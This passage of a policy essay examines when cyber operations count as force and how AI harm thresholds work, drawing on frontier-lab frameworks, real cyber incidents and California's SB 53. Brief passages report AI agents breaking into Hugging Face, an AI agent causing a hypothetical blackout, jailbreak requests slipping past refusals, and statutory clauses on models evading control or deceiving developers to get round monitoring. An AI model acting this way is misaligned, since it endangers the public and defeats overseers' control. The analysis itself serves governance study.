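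Most of the Tallinn experts thought this test would usually be unworkable for cyber operations, because a victim can seldom predict when an operation will be launched and its effects may follow very quickly. They preferred the "last possible window of opportunity", an approach that scholars developed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Under this approach, a state may use force early if the attacker is "clearly committed" to launching an armed attack and the state will lose its chance to defend itself effectively unless it acts. The attack need not be close in time, because the test depends on how long the victim can still defend itself effectively.

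Australia has adopted the same test. Its attorney-general, George Brandis, argued in 2017 that an attacker could launch a devastating cyber operation in a split second, and that it made no sense to forbid a state to act before then. Schmitt and Pakkam presume that the United States agrees, because it has used the approach for conventional force. Most states have not addressed the question in their national positions on cyber operations.

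France accepts self-defence against a cyberattack that is about to begin "in an imminent and certain manner", if the likely impact is serious enough. It rejects preventive self-defence, meaning force against an attack that is merely possible, and Brazil and Germany have given similar warnings. The African Union goes further in its common position, calling anticipatory self-defence "controversial", asking for more study and favouring a narrow reading of every exception to the ban on force. Schmitt and Pakkam cannot tell whether these doubts concern only cyber operations or anticipatory self-defence in general, which would be a much larger break with prevailing opinion.

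### The grid intrusion, found a day early

In version A of the grid case, suppose that engineers find the intruders' program a day before it is due to cut the power. They can delete it or disconnect the infected computers without invoking a right of self-defence, because the computers are on their own country's territory. The law on force matters only if they cannot remove the program in time and the only other way to stop it is to destroy a server in the intruders' country. Suppose also that the government expects the blackout to kill people and therefore regards it as an armed attack. If it expected only lost business, many other governments would say there was no armed attack to anticipate.

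- Under the *Caroline* test, the victim would probably have to wait. A day leaves time to deliberate, warn hospitals and confront the other government. By the time the need is "instant", the victim may have only minutes to destroy the server.
- Under the last-window test, it could destroy the server that day. A timer in the program is good evidence that the intruders are committed. Without one the evidence would be much weaker, since spies also keep hidden access to foreign networks without switching anything off.
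- Under the French test, it could act if the timer made the attack certain and a state was behind it. A suspicion that the intruders might one day cut the power would not be enough.
- If the African Union's doubts amount to a refusal, the victim would have to let the power fail before it used force. Its lawyers could still argue that the attack began when the intruders planted the program, which would avoid the issue of imminence altogether.

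The last-window test is the most practical of these and also the easiest to abuse. It depends partly on the victim's own view of how well it can defend itself, so a country with poor cyber defences could claim a right to strike sooner than a country with good ones.

Imminence also only gives the victim the right to respond earlier. It does not settle when the attacker broke the rule on force, and a red line has to define that breach. Imminence helps even less in version B, because the developer is not committed to attacking anybody, so a victim with a day's warning should ask the developer to switch the agent off.

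### From a feared harm to a testable ability

Capability thresholds apply earlier, while a model is still with its developer. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI sets thresholds in an area only if it can identify a plausible route from AI to harm on that scale and can measure the abilities involved. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way with the tools of about 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. That last condition is somewhat like the last-window test, since both concern cases in which waiting would leave nothing useful to do.

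OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a model that reaches the "High" level, meaning it significantly increases an existing danger. If a model reaches the "Critical" level by creating a danger with no ready precedent, safeguards are required even during development. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two comparable thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2.

| Threshold | Harm the developer fears | Ability that crosses the threshold |
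|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | More frequent attacks by non-state groups using known agents | Gives a novice meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known threat |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | A new agent that could kill millions | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a biological threat without human help |
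| OpenAI, cyber, High | Many more attacks of existing kinds | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Catastrophe caused by one actor who hacks military or industrial systems | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
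| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical | New risks that emerge faster than overseers can find them, including loss of control | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Catastrophe caused by known chemical or biological weapons | Gives significant help to people with basic technical training |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Catastrophe far beyond past ones such as the Covid-19 pandemic | Gives significant help to expert teams with novel weapons |

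Every row pairs a harm with a test that the developer can run before the harm occurs. The Beijing scientists used the same form in the IDAIS statement, under which no AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own "resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". The self-improvement row is unusual because it covers loss of control, rather than deaths or financial losses, and a comparison with conventional attacks could not cover that harm.

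The harm a model does may not match its ability. The deaths and losses in the grid case are each less than a hundredth of what OpenAI calls "severe harm", but the agent in version B may still run on a model that meets the Critical definition. A much weaker model could have caused the same blackout if the grid's defences had been poor enough.

The wording is also open to dispute. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) observes that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" identify the right danger but lack the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. An online commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the High cyber threshold vague and warns that AI might greatly strengthen human hackers before it automates anything. It also considers the Critical threshold extremely high.

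The same commentary argues for less haste, because small-scale misuse will probably come before large-scale misuse, and a developer that offers a model only through its own servers can withdraw it. This is plausible for most cyberattacks. It is less reassuring for a pathogen that spreads from person to person, because the first successful misuse might itself be catastrophic.

### How OpenAI applied its Critical threshold

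On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach that level. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. On a newer set of 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it took over a computer through a hardened browser once the browser had opened a file. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

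A hostile lawyer could still dispute the finding, because one half of the definition requires exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and the expert tests OpenAI describes covered only one browser and one operating system.

In August, OpenAI treated doubt as a reason to act, whereas France wants certainty before it will use force. Both standards are reasonable, because a developer that needlessly delays its own model loses time and money, while a state that needlessly strikes another country may start a war.

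OpenAI released Astra despite rating it Critical. Under the framework, the company must halt development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. It had already paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and it delayed other parts of Astra's development. It then judged its safeguards good enough. Part of its evidence was a test in which Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model. About one request in twelve therefore got past the model's refusals, though OpenAI had other safeguards in place. In November it gave a second model the same rating and released it to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

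The Critical threshold therefore triggers stronger safeguards, and OpenAI may cross it if it thinks those safeguards are sufficient. The company wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged its own precautions. It can also change the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it was already doing so in August. There were good reasons to revise the framework after that summer, but governments could hardly accept a treaty that let one party change a threshold as its own product approached it.

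OpenAI has since asked for more than a capability test. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company says a model needs a safety review before each new stage of development. It says it has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and that it held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

### A small chance of many deaths

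A test of a model's abilities does not measure how likely anyone is to use them to cause harm. Jackson and colleagues criticize current safety frameworks for measuring neither the probability nor the severity of the harm that might follow. Likelihood also matters when interpreting OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which draws on frontier safety laws. It refers to "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", and somebody has to decide how likely a risk must be to count as material. A risk threshold would address this directly by setting a maximum probability for harm of a given size.

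One hypothetical AI system has caused 50 deaths. Another has caused none, but its evaluators estimate a 1 per cent chance that somebody will use it within a year to start an outbreak that kills 10,000 people. The expected toll of the second is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 deaths, twice the toll of the first. A regulator who wants to save as many lives as possible should worry more about the second.

The case against that system depends entirely on the 1 per cent estimate. Evaluators could reach it by breaking the danger into steps, a method that Jackson and colleagues describe. Suppose they estimate a 20 per cent chance that a capable group tries, a 50 per cent chance that it gets past the safeguards, a 20 per cent chance that it then makes the pathogen and a 50 per cent chance that it releases it successfully. Multiplying these gives 1 per cent. Others could reach very different results without claiming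 anything absurd about any single step. If the developer's analysts halve each number, the result is about 0.06 per cent and the expected toll falls to six. If a rival government doubles each number, the result is 16 per cent and the expected toll rises to 1,600.

Waiting will not settle the argument either, because even if a 1 per cent forecast is correct, a year will pass without an outbreak 99 times out of 100. To rule out a 1 per cent risk with the usual 95 per cent confidence, evaluators would need about 300 comparable systems to each run for a year without an outbreak, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. By then developers would have replaced all of those systems with more capable ones.

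The case against the system that caused 50 deaths is stronger because investigators can count the dead. Its developer may still dispute what caused the deaths, as with the hospital's failed generator.

### Why nuclear and aviation practice transfers poorly

Aviation has limits of this kind. The US Federal Aviation Administration limits the probability of failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an OECD account of an expert discussion at the AI Action Summit, gives this figure as an example of a precise probabilistic threshold.

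Engineers can't check such a figure just by watching aeroplanes, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take more than 300 years to fly a billion hours. Instead, they calculate it from how often the parts fail. If a pump fails once in every thousand uses, and an independent backup pump does too, both will fail together about once in a million uses. An American study of nuclear reactors in 1975 was the first to apply this reasoning on a large scale, according to Jackson and colleagues, and aerospace and chemical engineers developed it further.

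The method assumes that engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail. That is a poor assumption for an AI system that performs many kinds of task in open-ended settings, has opaque internal workings, and may make errors that are not visible in its output. The danger also depends on people. Unlike a mechanical part, a terrorist looks for ways around the safety rules, and his chances of success change whenever defenders improve their security.

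The experts at the summit, who included representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries, identified similar obstacles: AI systems are new and keep changing, there are few past incidents to learn from, and the systems have too many uses for anyone to estimate all the risks. Some participants objected that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. That example shows that regulators need not wait for a long record before they start, but not that their first numbers will be reliable enough to justify accusing another country of breaking a treaty.

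The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues in 2024 were similarly torn. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), they agreed that risk thresholds should inform decisions about releasing AI systems (an average of 1.22), but agreed more strongly that companies might play down risks to stay below a threshold (1.44). They also worried that reliable methods of estimating risk are lacking (1.23). They doubted that thresholds from other industries suit AI (0.82), yet mildly favoured using them as a basis for AI thresholds (0.61). The last two answers are compatible, because society may tolerate about the same chance of disaster from an AI system as from a nuclear reactor, even if nobody can yet measure whether the AI system meets that limit.

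The methods may have improved since that survey, but in 2026 Jackson and colleagues still found no consensus on the best way to model AI risk. For now, estimates of probability seem better suited to choosing which abilities to test than to defining a breach. Drafters could also decide in advance who loses when the evidence is uncertain. Under the rule IDAIS proposed, developers would lose unless they had convincing evidence, such as rigorous tests or mathematical proofs. Such a rule would give developers a reason to look for better evidence, though it would not make an estimate more accurate.

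### Sabotaging a rival's AI project

Some strategists expect governments to act on their fears of AI long before any treaty body has finished assessing the risk. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would let a rival build AI that far exceeds human abilities, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it. Other states would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and the threat of sabotage would deter all states from attempting one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run to missile strikes on data centres.

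Their argument is about how states are likely to behave, so it does not depend on the law. A government that bombed a foreign data centre would still need a legal justification, because bombing is a use of force under any interpretation of the law. The *Caroline* test would not justify the strike while the training still had months to run. France would reject the strike as preventive, and the African Union's position offers no support for it.

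The last-window test offers the best argument for sabotaging a rival's AI system during training. A government could claim that this is its last chance to act because it will be defenceless once the rival has the finished system. But the test also requires that the rival be clearly committed to an armed attack, and training a model no more proves such a commitment than building a missile does. Intelligence about an actual plan to attack could satisfy this requirement, but a forecast of what the rival might do with its new power could not.

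The argument is even weaker if the fear is that the rival will lose control. Most of the Tallinn experts consider intention irrelevant once an armed attack has occurred, but their test for acting early depends on what the attacker is committed to doing. No one is committed to causing an accident, however likely it is, so the test offers no basis for using force early in the case that many advocates of red lines fear most.

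Some governments regard a cyber operation as force only if it causes physical damage. In their view, spoiling a training run without damaging any equipment would not be force, so the saboteur would not need to plead self-defence. The sabotage might still be unlawful on other grounds unless it qualified as a countermeasure, which must respond to an earlier breach of international law. At present, a state generally commits no such breach when its companies train a very capable model.

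A red-line treaty could change that. If it forbade states from letting their developers exceed a specified capability, one state could accuse a rival of a breach and present sabotaging its next training run as a proportionate way to make it comply. To avoid permitting such sabotage, the drafters would have to specify who decides whether a breach has occurred and what the other parties may do in response.

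## How states have judged real cyber operations

No international body routinely rules on cyber operations. The victim state is usually the first government to decide whether an operation broke the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, and it has to decide soon after the damage, when part of the evidence is secret. Since 2007, victims and their allies have blamed foreign states, expelled diplomats, imposed sanctions and charged individual hackers, but they have hardly ever said that the attacker used force in the Charter's sense.

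### Estonia and Stuxnet

In April 2007 the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn. Over the next three weeks, floods of junk traffic knocked government, bank and newspaper websites offline. The operations broke no equipment and killed nobody. According to the CCDCOE manual, neither Estonia nor other states publicly called them an armed attack, although many people called them "cyber war". The Tallinn experts agreed with the states, because the scale and effects were too small. The operations probably weren't a use of force either, since the manual gives a temporary denial of service that causes only inconvenience as an example of an operation unlikely to count. "Inconvenience" somewhat understates the effect on a country that already did most of its banking online.

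Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, changed the speed of the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz in Iran, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Outside analysts estimate that it wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges. Shahaf, in *Mind the Gap(s)*, calls the damage serious and irreversible, and notes that most people now accept that the United States and Israel were responsible, although neither country has acknowledged it.

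The Tallinn experts list Stuxnet among the clearest cases of a use of force, but they disagreed about whether it met the higher threshold of an armed attack. Some thought it did because it broke centrifuges, unless the attackers could justify it as anticipatory self-defence. The manual does not give the others' reasons for refusing to call it an armed attack. Their refusal is hard to reconcile with the experts' general view that force which damages property is also an armed attack if the harm is "significant". The experts could not agree even about a thousand wrecked machines in a guarded nuclear plant, so the word "significant" gives very little guidance.

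Iran's President Ahmadinejad admitted in November 2010 that somebody had caused problems for a limited number of centrifuges, but Iran did not formally claim to be the victim of an armed attack. Ten years later its armed forces published the definition of force that requires "widespread and grave" material damage. Schmitt and Pakkam report that the same declaration extends the prohibition on force to "vital national infrastructures", whether public or private. An Iranian lawyer could therefore argue either that the operation against Natanz was a use of force or that it was not.

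### The blackouts in Ukraine

The real events closest to version A of the grid case happened in Ukraine. On 23 December 2015, intruders took over control computers at three regional electricity distributors, opened the circuit breakers and cut off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. A year later, malware in a substation near Kyiv cut off roughly a fifth of the city's power for about an hour. Ukraine blamed Russia for both.

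Ukraine already considered itself the victim of Russian aggression that began in 2014, so it had little to gain from classifying each blackout separately. The United States treated the blackouts as crimes, and in 2020 its prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over these and other operations.

The blackouts are a weak precedent for version A because they were much shorter. In the 2015 attack, customers lost at most 225,000 × 6 = 1.35 million customer-hours of electricity. If the region in version A has the same number of customers, they lost 27 million customer-hours over five days, twenty times as much. A government's failure to mention the Charter after a six-hour blackout therefore doesn't mean that it accepts a five-day one.

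The real attack did more harm than the invented one in one respect, because the 2015 intruders overwrote the built-in software of devices that connect substations to their control rooms, and the distributors had to replace the devices. Shahaf notes that under the law of armed conflict, most of the Tallinn experts counted interference with a system's functioning as damage if repair "requires replacement of physical components". Article 2(4) belongs to a different body of law, but a lawyer who borrowed the test could find a small amount of physical damage in Ukraine and none in version A, where the equipment survived.

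### NotPetya

In June 2017, attackers hid a destructive program called NotPetya in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not recover their files. Within hours it spread to companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion, roughly seven times the loss in the grid case.

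Within days of NotPetya, lawyers at the NATO centre in Tallinn said they knew of no effects comparable to those of an armed attack. In February 2018 Britain, the United States and several allies blamed the Russian military. Britain accused Russia of disregarding Ukraine's sovereignty, and the White House called NotPetya the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history, but neither called it a use of force. In 2019 the Dutch foreign ministry wrote, in a letter quoted by the Lieber Institute, that there was still "no international consensus" on whether an operation with dire consequences but no deaths or physical destruction could be an armed attack.

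Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers for its losses from NotPetya, and the insurers relied on a clause that excluded hostile or warlike action. Courts in New Jersey ruled for Merck in 2022 and 2023, holding that the clause referred to traditional military action. The rulings interpret an insurance contract, not the Charter, but they are still awkward for the effects approach. The judges had no stake in the diplomacy, and in deciding what ordinary words about war mean, they gave more weight to the means used than to the size of the losses.

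### From Viasat to Poland

About an hour before Russian troops crossed into Ukraine on 24 February 2022, an attack disabled satellite modems on a network run by the American company Viasat. Tens of thousands of customers across Europe lost their connection. A German manufacturer lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines, though they kept generating power. Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems but said that a factory reset could restore the old ones. That statement is evidence against physical damage under the Tallinn majority's wartime test. The EU, Britain and the United States blamed Russia in May. The EU called the attack unacceptable and part of an illegal invasion, so it did not need to rule separately on the modems.

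Albania was not at war in July 2022, when intruders attacked the government's online services and tried to erase its data. In September, Prime Minister Edi Rama blamed Iran, described the operation as aggression by a state, and gave Iranian diplomats 24 hours to leave. He later said that his government had considered invoking Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty. Albania broke off diplomatic relations instead. It came closer than any other NATO ally to calling a cyberattack an armed attack, but it has never published a position on what it considers an armed attack.

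Politicians freely describe cyber operations as war. In May 2022 Costa Rica's new president, Rodrigo Chaves, said that the country was "at war" with Conti, a ransomware gang that had crippled its finance ministry. A year later, in a legal position quoted by Schmitt and Pakkam, Costa Rica defined cyber force by harm "analogous to a conventional weapon". The gang's attack would probably not have met that standard, even if a state had been behind it.

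On 29 December 2025, intruders attacked more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million people. They left some controllers unusable, but the power and heating stayed on. Prime Minister Donald Tusk blamed groups linked to the Russian services. Poland's computer emergency team compared the attack to arson, which is a crime rather than a breach of the UN Charter. The attack probably fell short of Poland's own published example of a use of force, which is "permanent and significant damage" to a power plant.

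The third column of the table gives the Tallinn experts' published view for the first two rows. For the other operations, it shows the result of applying their approach.

| Operation | Harm | Under the experts' approach | How the victim described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, 2007 | Websites offline at intervals for three weeks | Not an armed attack, and probably not force | Did not publicly call it an armed attack |
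| Stuxnet, found in 2010 | About 1,000 centrifuges wrecked | Force. The experts divided over armed attack | Admitted limited problems, with no formal claim of armed attack |
| Ukraine, 2015 and 2016 | 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours, then part of Kyiv for an hour | Arguable: short outages and little physical damage | Blamed Russia, within a wider complaint of aggression |
| NotPetya, 2017 | About $10 billion worldwide | Disputed, because most of the harm was economic | Ukraine blamed Russia, and allies spoke of sovereignty and cost |
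| Viasat, 2022 | Tens of thousands of modems disabled | Arguable: loss of functionality that a reset could cure | The EU called it unacceptable and part of an illegal invasion |
| Albania, 2022 | Government services disrupted and data erased | Probably not an armed attack | Spoke of aggression and cut relations, without invoking Article 5 |
| Poland, 2025 | Controllers disabled, with no blackout | Arguable: some physical damage, but of small extent | Blamed Russian-linked groups and compared the attack to arson |

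### The rule book on the shelf

Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany, two Israeli lawyers, were the first to study this pattern at length, in *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (2018). They examined eleven cyber operations from after the first *Tallinn Manual* came out in 2013, and asked whether the states involved behaved as though they accepted its rules. They concluded that it was unclear whether states were ready to accept the rules, and that states showed "uneven interest" in making the law more certain. They also thought that a growing need to respond to attacks together might make governments look more favourably on the manual.

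Case studies suit the question better than position papers do, but a government's silence can have more than one explanation. A government that does not mention Article 2(4) may reject the manual's interpretation of it, or may accept that interpretation but think the attack was too small. These explanations are hard to tell apart using only eleven incidents, most of which fell below any plausible threshold.

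Later work has mostly counted government statements. Schmitt and Pakkam, and the survey of NATO members reported by ComplexDiscovery, find that governments have moved much closer to the manual's wording since 2018. This supports the prediction in *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* about the manual's prospects, but it does not overturn the paper's finding about conduct, since neither work repeats the case studies. The reactions to Viasat and Albania suggest that governments have become better at jointly blaming an attacker but are still just as reluctant to say that the attacker used force.

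### Whether people judge equal harm alike

Under Rule 69 of the manual, equally harmful attacks deserve equal treatment, whatever the weapon. In *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (2019), the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether the public thinks that way. They gave Americans descriptions of an attack on the United States and randomly varied the means of attack. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack, even when they judged it comparable in magnitude to an attack by other means.

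In strategy, a "firebreak" is a difference in kind, such as the one between conventional and nuclear weapons, that keeps a conflict from escalating. Slides from the Hoover Institution (2020) quote a definition of a threshold as a "negotiated, declared, or tacitly understood delimiter" between measures short of war and full-scale conflict. Lawyers have tried to negotiate and declare a threshold based on effects, but the experiment suggests that the threshold the public tacitly understands also depends on the means used.

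This is a serious difficulty for the effects approach, though smaller than it first appears. Kreps and Schneider asked people what the country should do, not whether the act was unlawful, which is the question under Article 2(4). Someone could think a cyberattack just as unlawful as a missile strike with the same results, yet prefer sanctions because she doubts that the government has found the right culprit. The experiment is better evidence of when a democracy will fight back than of how its lawyers will classify the attack. When governments decide whether an attack was unlawful, though, they do consider how the country should respond.

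Related experiments complicate the finding by showing that the public does weigh effects when it compares one cyberattack with another. In *Warring from the virtual to the real*, Kreps and Das kept the means constant and varied the harm and the certainty about who was responsible. Support for retaliatory air strikes rose sharply when a cyberattack killed Americans instead of costing them money. When both political parties agreed on the culprit, support rose by less, but for a wider range of responses.

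The Monkey Cage (2018), a political science blog then at the *Washington Post*, reported on a wargame and a survey of 800 people about a crisis with cyber options. About 52 per cent of respondents chose to de-escalate, 30 per cent chose a mild diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 per cent preferred an escalatory attack. Wargame players acting as Beijing's decision-makers tended to wait, gather intelligence and lobby. These results support the idea that cyber crises make people cautious, but neither the wargame nor the survey included a conventional attack of equal harm, so they do not replicate Kreps and Schneider's comparison.

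This caution has limits. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a wargame with 580 players in which cyber operations threatened nuclear forces. They tested whether uncertainty about the technology made players strike first or hold back, and whether certainty made them more aggressive. Fear about their own side's vulnerabilities did not lead players directly to use nuclear weapons. Players who were confident in their own cyber weapon were more dangerous, because they attacked the other side's forces more aggressively. People may see a cyberattack as less than war when they suffer one, but plan more boldly when they can launch one.

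### Why victims say so little

A government that accuses another of using force must expect demands for proof. ComplexDiscovery reports that international law does not oblige a state to disclose its evidence when it attributes an operation, though several NATO members think that openness helps cooperation. But an accusation without evidence persuades few people who doubted it. The best evidence often comes from spies inside the attacker's networks, and publishing it helps the attacker find them. In the *Oil Platforms* case, the United States lost its argument about the missile for lack of proof even though the fighting was in plain view, and a cyber operation is much harder to prove in public.

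Governments also want to keep their own options open. Mačák, in *On the Shelf, but Close at Hand*, attributes much of the lack of regulation to a strategic dilemma peculiar to cyberspace. For a state with a capable cyber command, a strict reading of Article 2(4) would protect its own power grid but also condemn its intrusions into other countries' grids. Mačák begins with a *New York Times* report that in late 2018 the US Cyber Command targeted individual Russian hackers to deter them from interfering in the midterm elections. An American lawyer who had recently described similar Russian operations as force would have had to explain why the US operation was different.

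The Hoover slides describe this interest from the American side. They call managing thresholds vital at the low end of conflict, so that American cyberattacks do not cause escalation, and at the high end, to deter a strategic attack on the United States. A country that wants to launch cyberattacks without causing escalation has a reason to leave the threshold where it is, even when it is the victim of an operation just below it.

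The other drawback of speaking is that people expect action afterwards. If a prime minister announces an armed attack, which means the country may lawfully fight, the opposition will ask why it isn't fighting. Had Albania invoked NATO's Article 5, each ally would have had to decide what help it owed Albania over a set of wiped servers, and a weak response might have damaged NATO more than the hackers did. Barack Obama avoided similar pressure in 2014 by calling North Korea's attack on Sony Pictures costly "cybervandalism" rather than an act of war, which left him free to respond with sanctions.

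### Room beneath the threshold

Whatever its causes, states' silence helps an attacker who wants to stay below the line. If states treat only deaths and extensive destruction as certain to cross it, a competent cyber unit can steal, disrupt and frighten without causing either. The victim may still call the operation a breach of sovereignty or a forbidden intervention. NATO members largely agree that substantial harmful effects on another state's territory would breach sovereignty, and that tampering with an election can be a forbidden intervention. But the victim's options are then expulsions, sanctions and countermeasures, and an attacker can estimate those consequences in advance.

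Kello (2021), in *Cyber legalism*, calls this the West's "punishment problem". Other countries repeatedly harm Western political and economic interests, and Western leaders repeatedly warn how grave this is, but the attackers are not punished enough to deter them. He blames much of this on the legalistic habit of judging each operation on its own and finding it too small for a strong response. He argues that governments should respond to the combined effect of many operations, which is close to the accumulation theory that France and Singapore accept.

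His diagnosis fits the Russian operations against Ukraine, where two blackouts preceded NotPetya. The law is less clearly the cause. A government that wanted to answer NotPetya more severely could have taken larger countermeasures without calling the attack a use of force, and risk-averse governments would probably find another reason for caution if the legal one disappeared.

Michael Schmitt argued in 2017, in an article that Shahaf builds on, that a clearer threshold would prevent escalation through misunderstanding, strengthen deterrence and make relations between states more stable. Shahaf adds that vague rules breed cynicism, because governments use them to justify whatever they have already done and people stop trusting the law. Both arguments are sound but incomplete. An attacker can also use a clear line to judge exactly how much it can do, and the clearest lines available, death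 and physical destruction, leave the most room for harmful operations below them. Clarity would help the victim most if states also agreed on how to respond to operations just below the line, but they have spent far less effort on that.

### The case that silence is restraint

A more favourable reading of the same record is that governments seldom call cyber operations uses of force because very few of them are. Estonia's websites came back online, the power cut in Kyiv lasted an hour, and a foreign ministry that didn't mention Article 2(4) may have applied the test and correctly found that it wasn't met. On this view, the law is working and the lack of accusations reflects sound judgement.

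Borghard and Lonergan (2019) explain why cyber incidents rarely escalate. A state that wants to retaliate with a cyberattack may lack suitable access when it needs it. Even with access, the effects are uncertain and often limited, and using a capability may mean giving up something valuable. The state could retaliate with bombs instead, but they expect this to happen only rarely, because the original cyberattack usually does too little harm to justify it. In May 2019, Israel bombed a building in Gaza where it said Hamas hackers worked, but the two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes. A month later, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off an air strike, and the United States reportedly disabled Iranian military computers instead. Both governments would presumably have found the cyber option less useful for de-escalating if the law had treated it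 as equal to an air strike.

National positions have converged, which further supports this reading. In their survey of NATO members, Kasper and Veersalu regard these published positions as often the only public evidence of how a state interprets the law, because most cyber operations are covert or deniable. At the UN, however, the working group open to all members finished five years of talks in July 2025 with the application of international law still among its most contested subjects, and passed the matter to a new permanent body.

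The favourable reading explains most of the table, but not Stuxnet. The experts agreed that the attacker had used force, the harm was physical, and Iran had strong political reasons to complain about the suspected culprits, yet it made no formal claim. This is a single case from 2010, when almost no state had published a position, so it is weak evidence of what a government would do now. But it does show that a victim's silence does not mean the operation fell below the threshold.

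Nobody has shown that any operation in the table killed anyone, so the record also lacks a precedent for the most important part of version A, the eight deaths. If those deaths count as effects of the intrusion, the victim's government would have no precedent to follow, and the experiment by Kreps and Das suggests that its voters would be far less patient than they were about NotPetya. If the deaths do not count, the precedents suggest that the government would name the foreign cyber unit, impose sanctions, perhaps charge a few officers who will never stand trial, and avoid the words "use of force".

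## Harm thresholds in AI law, tested on the incidents of 2026

States never agreed on a numerical threshold for when a cyber operation counts as force, so a government that declines to call one force can always say it was too small. California and New York have set thresholds for AI of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The European Union has no such number, but its AI Act lists the harms that count, and a code of practice sets a deadline for reporting each.

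These laws impose duties linked to a stated level of harm, but they don't forbid the harm itself. If a model kills 60 people, California's attorney general can seek a penalty under the state's AI law when the developer hides the event, misleads the public or ignores its own safety plan, but not for the deaths themselves, which other laws may cover. The harm thresholds are therefore not red lines, but they are the closest thing in AI law to a red line defined by a stated level of harm.

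### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers "frontier" models, the ones above its threshold for training compute. Its central term is "catastrophic risk", which combines harm with conduct. The harm is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, and it must arise from a single incident. In that incident the model must also be doing one of these things:

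- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition requires both the harm figure and the conduct. If a chatbot gave 60 patients the wrong dose of a medicine and they died, the case would meet the harm figure but probably not the conduct requirement. An agent that escapes its developer's control but poses no danger on that scale meets only the conduct requirement. The definition is therefore narrower than one based only on outcomes or only on conduct. The legislators also did not define "cyberattack" or "evading the control", the terms a developer's lawyers would dispute first.

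The law requires only a loose causal link between the developer's work and the harm. The work must "materially contribute" to the harm but need not be its main cause, and the risk must be foreseeable and material. A developer whose model helped to design a pathogen can therefore still be responsible if a terrorist releases it. The legislators excluded harm from information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere, and harm from lawful activity of the federal government.

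SB 53 requires a large developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must describe capability thresholds, which the developer sets rather than the state. Jackson and colleagues note that SB 53 and the AI Act both leave the methods of risk assessment largely undefined.

The duty to report an event depends on a different term, "critical safety incident", and here a single injury can be enough. Developers must report any of the following:

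- somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a loss of control over a model causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The clause on deception requires no harm, but it does not apply when the developer was running a test designed to provoke deception. A developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million, less than a thousandth of the $1.4 billion lost in the grid case.

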